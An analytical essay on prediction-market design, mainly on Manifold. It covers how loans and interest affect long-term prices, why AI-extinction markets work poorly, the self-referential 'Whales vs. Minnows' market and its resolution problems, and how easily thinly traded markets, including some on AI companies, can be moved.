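*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans can never fully make up for the wait, because they arrive after the trader has paid and always add up to less than the stake. Its example is a M100 bet on a fair coin that pays out after a week. For someone who values mana 1% less for each day they have to wait, the bet is worth −M6.8 without loans and −M6.6 with them. If Manifold instead paid interest of 1% a day on the stake, the bet would be worth −M0.07.

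A week is too short to show the full effect of loans, though, because the trader gets back only 7% of the stake, compared with 97% over a year. If traders could earn 4% a month elsewhere and borrow without a cap, daily loans of 1% would lower the highest price that can go uncorrected from 37.5% to about 15% for a one-year market, and from 90% to about 55% for a five-year one. That is a big improvement, but a price of 55% for an impossible event is still useless as a forecast.

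King worried that larger loans would create "massive bankruptcy risk". Suppose a trader buys NO at 90 cents but puts up only a fifth of the price and borrows the rest. They stake 18 cents to make 10, a return of 56%. If the event happens, they lose the 18 cents and owe another 72. Rare events are especially dangerous for a lender, who may see years of small, steady profits before one loss ruins the borrower.

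The damage on Manifold seems to have been limited so far. Some users have described positions they would have to pay to exit, because they owe more than their shares would sell for. But a commenter on Daniel's post *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) argued that accounts falling below zero cost Manifold a trivial amount of mana compared with what interest would.

### What the platforms now pay

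In January 2026, Manifold added a second kind of loan, at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year. Users could borrow up to 100% of their net worth in total and up to 5% on any one market. A commenter noticed that the total limit partly brings back the old problem, because traders who expect to reach it will save their borrowing for markets that resolve soon.

Manifold also began paying 5% annual interest on positions, then withdrew it because people were creating fake markets to collect it. One user had said on Daniel's post that they would do roughly this by opening a long-term market called "resolves YES" and putting nearly their whole balance into it. Even without the abuse, 5% a year would have made little difference to a trader earning 4% a month. Daniel made a similar point, that interest makes up for what a bond would pay but not for the profit good bettors could make on their next bet.

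Interest helps more on real-money exchanges, where many people would otherwise keep their money in a savings account. Kalshi introduced it at 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions, so that customers wouldn't have to choose between earning interest and making a trade. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% to customers whose average balance is at least $250. For someone who could earn 4% elsewhere, that rate lowers the five-year limit from 17.8% to roughly 2.5%.

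Polymarket pays a 4% annual reward on some positions "to keep long-term pricing accurate". In *Guesstimate for prediction market returns*, a LessWrong user offers a calculator like King's that includes such rewards. A trader who is 95% sure of an event and buys YES at 90 cents, with 200 days to go, expects to earn 10.3% a year without the reward and 14.6% with it. But as of March 2026, Polymarket listed 13 eligible questions, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine.

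Kalshi also planned to allow trading with borrowed money on some of its markets, according to Hoffman (2026) in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* that Kalshi's clearing house had asked for approval to let a few large traders post less than full collateral.

### Betting on extinction

Markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity have a further problem, because people who buy YES won't be alive to collect if they are right. A NO share pays out in every future in which its owner can spend the money, and so does any other investment they might have made. The trader's own estimate of the probability of extinction therefore doesn't affect which investment is better. Someone who puts it at 30% has the same financial reason to buy NO as someone who puts it at zero, which is that the return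 on NO, 1/(1 − m), exceeds the return on the alternative, (1 + r)^T.

For a market with 14 years to run, that means a YES price above 99.8% if traders can earn 4% a month elsewhere, or above 42% if they can earn 4% a year. At lower prices, neither side is worth holding to the end as an investment. People may still trade to express an opinion or in the hope of selling at a better price.

It isn't clear whether the resulting price will be too high or too low. An EA Forum post argued that such markets will understate the risk, because people who think the price is too low have little incentive to buy YES. King's argument suggests that the price could just as easily stay too high.

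In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov invited LessWrong readers to trade on several Manifold questions of this kind. On the question of how AI will kill everyone if it does, the leading answer was a slow monopolisation of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. A commenter replied that since traders in many of these markets can't benefit from a YES resolution, the prices are "mana-weighted polls". That seems right, though they are rather odd polls, because the people with the most mana earned it on other subjects.

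Winning traders could live to collect on some of Kendiukhov's other questions, such as whether there will be an international moratorium on advanced AI by the end of 2033. They would still have to wait years.

Another LessWrong user created markets on smaller AI disasters with different death tolls to estimate how quickly the probability falls as the toll rises. Most people would survive these disasters and could be paid. But using those prices to estimate the probability of extinction requires assuming that large disasters follow the same pattern as small ones. Many people who worry about AI expect few warnings before a sudden catastrophe, a view the markets' creator simply finds implausible. The creator also hadn't decided whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus.

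A more radical proposal is to pay traders without waiting for the event. The market closes at a random time, and most traders' rewards depend on how their forecasts compare with the last one made. This avoids both the long wait and the problem that winning traders may not live to be paid. It works only if enough traders report what they believe. If a tenth of them are trying to push the forecast in one direction, there is about a one-in-ten chance that one of them will make the last forecast. Because each trader tries to predict what later, better-informed traders will think, the forecast will also tend to miss any catastrophe that arrives before people have learned anything new.

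## Whales vs. Minnows: a market decided by its own traders

In early April 2023, King opened a Manifold market called Whales vs. Minnows. Its question was whether traders would "hold at least 10000x as many YES shares" as there were "traders holding NO shares". Traders with very large balances (whales) could win by buying enough YES shares, and traders with small balances (minnows) could win if enough of them bought NO shares, however little each spent.

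This was a self-referential market, one whose outcome depends on what its own traders do. Manifold had hosted such markets as jokes from the beginning. The May 2023 *Mantic Monday* column on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten mentions one on whether at least 100 people would bet on it and another on whether its probability would end in an even number. King's version gave people on both sides a reason to keep spending and recruiting.

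### What each side could gain

Let Y be the number of YES shares that traders hold and N the number of people holding NO. The whales win if Y ≥ 10,000 × N, and each winning share pays M1.

Suppose 100 people hold NO, the whales hold exactly 1,000,000 YES shares, and the price of YES is 80%. The whales are just ahead. Then one more person spends M1 on about five NO shares. The whales now need 1,010,000 shares, and the extra 10,000 will cost them at least M8,000.

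A whale who already holds 500,000 shares may have reason to keep buying, since they will collect M500,000 if YES wins and nothing if it loses. If buying another 10,000 shares raises the chance of winning by just two percentage points, that is worth M10,000 on the old shares alone. The same reasoning applies each time another minnow arrives, so each purchase can make sense even if the whale would never have agreed to the total at the start.

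The minnows had a similar reason to recruit. M100 cost about $1 at the time, so paying a friend $5 to join was equivalent to spending M500. Someone holding 20,000 NO shares would gain from the payment if it raised the chance of NO by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The whales also stood to win much less than they risked. Each pair of YES and NO shares is backed by M1, so if the whales hold a million YES shares and paid M800,000 for them, the other M200,000 must have come from the market's pool and from people betting on NO. That M200,000 is the most the whales can win, so they need at least an 80% chance of winning to break even on average.

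For YES to stay reasonably cheap, somebody with a lot of mana had to bet on NO, because a hundred minnows who spent M1 each contributed only M100. Rich traders could therefore bet on the minnows' side too, and profit from a crowd of people who had staked almost nothing.

### How it ended

According to Alexander, the minnows cheated first. They asked friends to open Manifold accounts and join the market, which he thought might have been "semi-fair", and then began paying people real money to do the same. The whales, mostly King, came up with their own cheats.

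The minnows appear to have won. Accrue's *Manifold Markets*, a listing of the site's most heavily traded questions, shows YES at 8%, with 1,366 traders and a volume of M6.3 million, or about $63,000 at the 2023 price of mana. If all of that volume had gone into YES at an average of M0.80 a share, the whales would have held about 7.9 million shares, and 788 NO holders would have been certain to beat them. Fewer would have been enough in practice because the volume also includes NO purchases and sales.

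King didn't report finishing the retrospective he had planned. He has commented on his losses only through the leaderboard joke on his Manifund profile, where he doesn't specify how much of them came from Whales vs. Minnows. He was, however, the main backer of the side that seems to have lost.

### The creator's stake

King had bet on the whales, and as the market's creator he could choose when it closed. Since Y and N kept changing, the closing time could decide the outcome. Suppose the whales were ahead for one hour a day. With a random closing time, they would win one time in 24, but a creator who had bet on them could close the market during that hour and win every time. King could have done this without misreporting anything, so a rule against dishonest resolutions wouldn't have covered it.

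The repair was to bring in a council of three users and to let a Bitcoin hash ending in 00 set the closing time. Bitcoin's network adds a block of transactions to its public record about every ten minutes. Each block has a hash, an unpredictable string of characters computed from its contents. Each character can take 16 values, so a hash ends in 00 one time in 256. A market that closes at the first such hash has about a 43% chance of closing within a day and a 2% chance of still being open after a week.

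The random close meant King did not control the timing. It also removed an advantage that a fixed deadline would have given the whales, since one rich trader can buy a million shares in the last ten seconds, but nobody can recruit 100 people that quickly. Instead, each side had to stay ahead for as long as possible. A Bitcoin miner could have interfered by throwing away a block with an unwelcome hash, but would have had little reason to, because doing so would have cost about $175,000 in April 2023, far more than the market's entire volume.

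However, the hash couldn't determine who counted as a trader. A person still had to decide how to count a minnow who had opened three accounts, or whether to count one who had joined only because someone paid $5. Excluding 50 recruits would have lowered the whales' target by 500,000 shares. Three judges are better than one for such decisions, but only if they hold no shares and the creator hasn't picked them for their sympathies. Changing the arrangements partway through also changed the bet for people who had already bought shares.

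Manifold staff knew about the more general problem. One of them wrote on LessWrong that the company was considering letting creators delegate resolution to somebody else, which some creators already did informally. The company had also added a way for users to rate how a creator resolved a market.

Letting a larger group decide doesn't guarantee independence either. *Self-resolving*, a Manifold topic page about markets that settle themselves, compares them to Polymarket, where holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on disputed outcomes. According to a summary of Nicole and Pogkas in *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, nine anonymous holders have enough UMA to sway those votes. Anyone who can bet on a question and vote on its answer has the same conflict of interest King had, with much more money involved.

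The topic page recommends resolving such markets by a poll. That would make wealth matter less, but money can still influence a count of people. In Whales vs. Minnows, the minnows were able to pay people to join their side.

### Wealth or foresight

Alexander treated the episode mostly as a cautionary tale. Manifold is meant to be fun, he wrote, but "instead of having fun, you might choose to ruin your life." Manifold commissioned an account of the episode from the blogger Resident Contrarian and ran it in its newsletter, so the company evidently didn't want people to forget what happened.

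The more serious criticism came on the EA Forum a year later. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* disputes the idea, from Manifold's launch post, that mana ends up with the best forecasters. In self-referential markets, which users nicknamed "whalebait", rich traders could make mana "without predicting anything other than the spending of the superwealthy". They could then use that mana to move prices on questions about war or AI.

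A frequent Manifold user replied that most of the post's criticisms were false or out of date, but agreed that this one had been true in the past. The user said Whales vs. Minnows had been the high point of whalebait and had supplied half the profit of the site's top trader at the time. That trader still ranked third after Manifold stopped counting whalebait profits, which the user took as a sign that people who are good at whalebait tend to be good at other markets too. But the biggest winner in Whales vs. Minnows had since lost all of those winnings on bad predictions.

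Two traders are too few to show whether whalebait rewards forecasting skill. The biggest winner's later losses suggest that people who can't forecast eventually lose their mana, as expected in theory, but they can distort prices until then. The critic also pointed out that a large profit isn't evidence of skill unless you know how much the trader risked to make it. A profit of M100,000 is much more impressive on a stake of M200,000 than on one of M5 million.

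Traders can profit from predicting each other even when the question is about the outside world. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) discusses a prediction-market tournament whose leading players tried to guess, for example, whether someone who was losing on a market would double down or sell. The column concludes that the winners were probably brilliant, but that only some of their brilliance was in prediction. An ordinary market still eventually pays the people who were right about the event, but King's market had no outside event, so the whole task was to guess what the other traders would do.

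### What Manifold changed

Manifold's rules now let moderators mark a self-referential market as "unranked", so profits from it don't count towards the site's leagues, where users compete for position. Manifold can also withhold the bonuses it normally pays when a market attracts traders. Otherwise, it would reward people for running contests over who could recruit the most friends. At the rates in the same rules, a market with 1,366 traders would normally earn its creator nearly M1,600 and add about M7,600 to its pool.

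The user who replied on the EA Forum said that Manifold had started hiding whalebait after Whales vs. Minnows, and that large markets of this kind were "effectively dead" by 2024. That makes it plausible that King's market prompted the change. But the rules are undated and don't mention the market. They also treat coin flips and questions about a creator's dinner much like whalebait, so Manifold may just have been tidying up its leagues.

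The league rule also doesn't address the critic's main complaint, because winners keep their mana and can spend it on other questions. In the comments, the critic suggested that personal markets could pay out in a currency that people can't use on political markets. Doing the same for self-referential markets would let people play these games without giving the winners more influence over forecasts, though a prize that can't be spent elsewhere might attract fewer players.

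### Moving an ordinary price

A large trader can also push up the price of a market on an election or a scientific discovery, but buying YES shares in those markets doesn't normally change the outcome. If the true probability is 5% and someone buys 100 YES shares at an average of M0.50, they should expect to lose M45, and the people who sell to them or push the price back down should expect to gain it. In Whales vs. Minnows, buying YES made YES more likely, so other traders had no independent probability to push the price back towards.

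Alexander tested the ordinary case with a market on whether Manifold's Austin Chen would be charged with a felony. He spent M200, about $2, to raise the price from 5% to 95%. Other traders brought it back to 5% within an hour.

He had less luck in early 2022, when he tried to correct a price he believed was wrong. Manifold put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 36%, while most of the other forecasts he had collected were between about 48% and 60%. He bought some shares, and the price "snapped back to just as wrong as it was before". Russia invaded soon afterwards. A price that recovers quickly from a large trade therefore isn't necessarily right.

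A field experiment published in March 2025 gives much better evidence than either anecdote. The researchers made random trades in 817 Manifold markets and recorded prices every hour. The effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

The researchers explain this with a model in which traders who see a price rise can't tell whether the buyer was a manipulator or knew something, so they partly believe the new price. As the price gets closer to its old level, correcting it becomes less profitable and the correction slows down. Everyone could see that Chen hadn't been charged with anything, but on an obscure question the new price may be the best information most traders have.

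### Citing thin markets on AI

Many questions about AI companies are obscure in this way. A 2026 LessWrong post criticised well-known bloggers, including Alexander, for citing prices from markets with very little trading. One was a Polymarket question on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion. Moving its price from 90% to 75% would take $59 by the post's calculation, or $370 after allowing for offers on the other side of the market. A Manifold market that Alexander cited had seen almost no trading for six days.

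The post also discusses markets on whether the US government would ban Anthropic's AI model Claude by the end of March. On Polymarket, a $1,000 trade would have moved the price by about 20 points. On Kalshi, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was about 40 cents, so the quoted price could jump by 20 points or more depending on which offer the last trader had accepted. Anyone who took such a jump as a reaction to the news could easily be wrong.

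Commenters objected that moving a price briefly is much cheaper than keeping it there. One said that someone could push a Kalshi market on colonising Mars by 2050 to 85% for about $500, but guessed that holding it there for more than a few hours would cost millions. Another cited Polymarket's average squared error, which is 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000 of trading and 0.02 for those above $1 million. Giving a 70% chance to something that then happens produces an error of 0.09, so even small markets are useful on average.

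Both sides have a point, but about different uses of a price. The averages are little help in telling whether a particular market moved ten points yesterday because of news or a single $40 bet. Before citing such a move, a reader should check how much was traded, how many people traded and whether the price held for a few days.

Small trades can also carry real information. In May 2023, a little-traded Manifold market concerned a forthcoming statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of several leading AI companies later signed. Manifold reported afterwards that AI researchers had leaked information through the market more than a week before the statement was published. Bets worth about $3 were enough to move the price. The market's creator was also trading in it, and some users feared a dishonest resolution. Outsiders watching the price had no good way to tell whether a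 leak or manipulation had moved it.

High volume doesn't guarantee a reliable price either. Accrue's listing includes a market about its own trading volume in which 51 people traded M13.9 million. It also includes "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?", with 1,105 traders, M7.3 million in volume and a price of 5%. The EA Forum critic says that on a handful of long-term markets, often about extinction, a few very rich users have held the price where they want it, even though doing so is practically certain to lose them mana. Manifold's rules also let moderators exclude questions about whether AI will kill everyone from the leagues, because nobody could ever resolve them YES.
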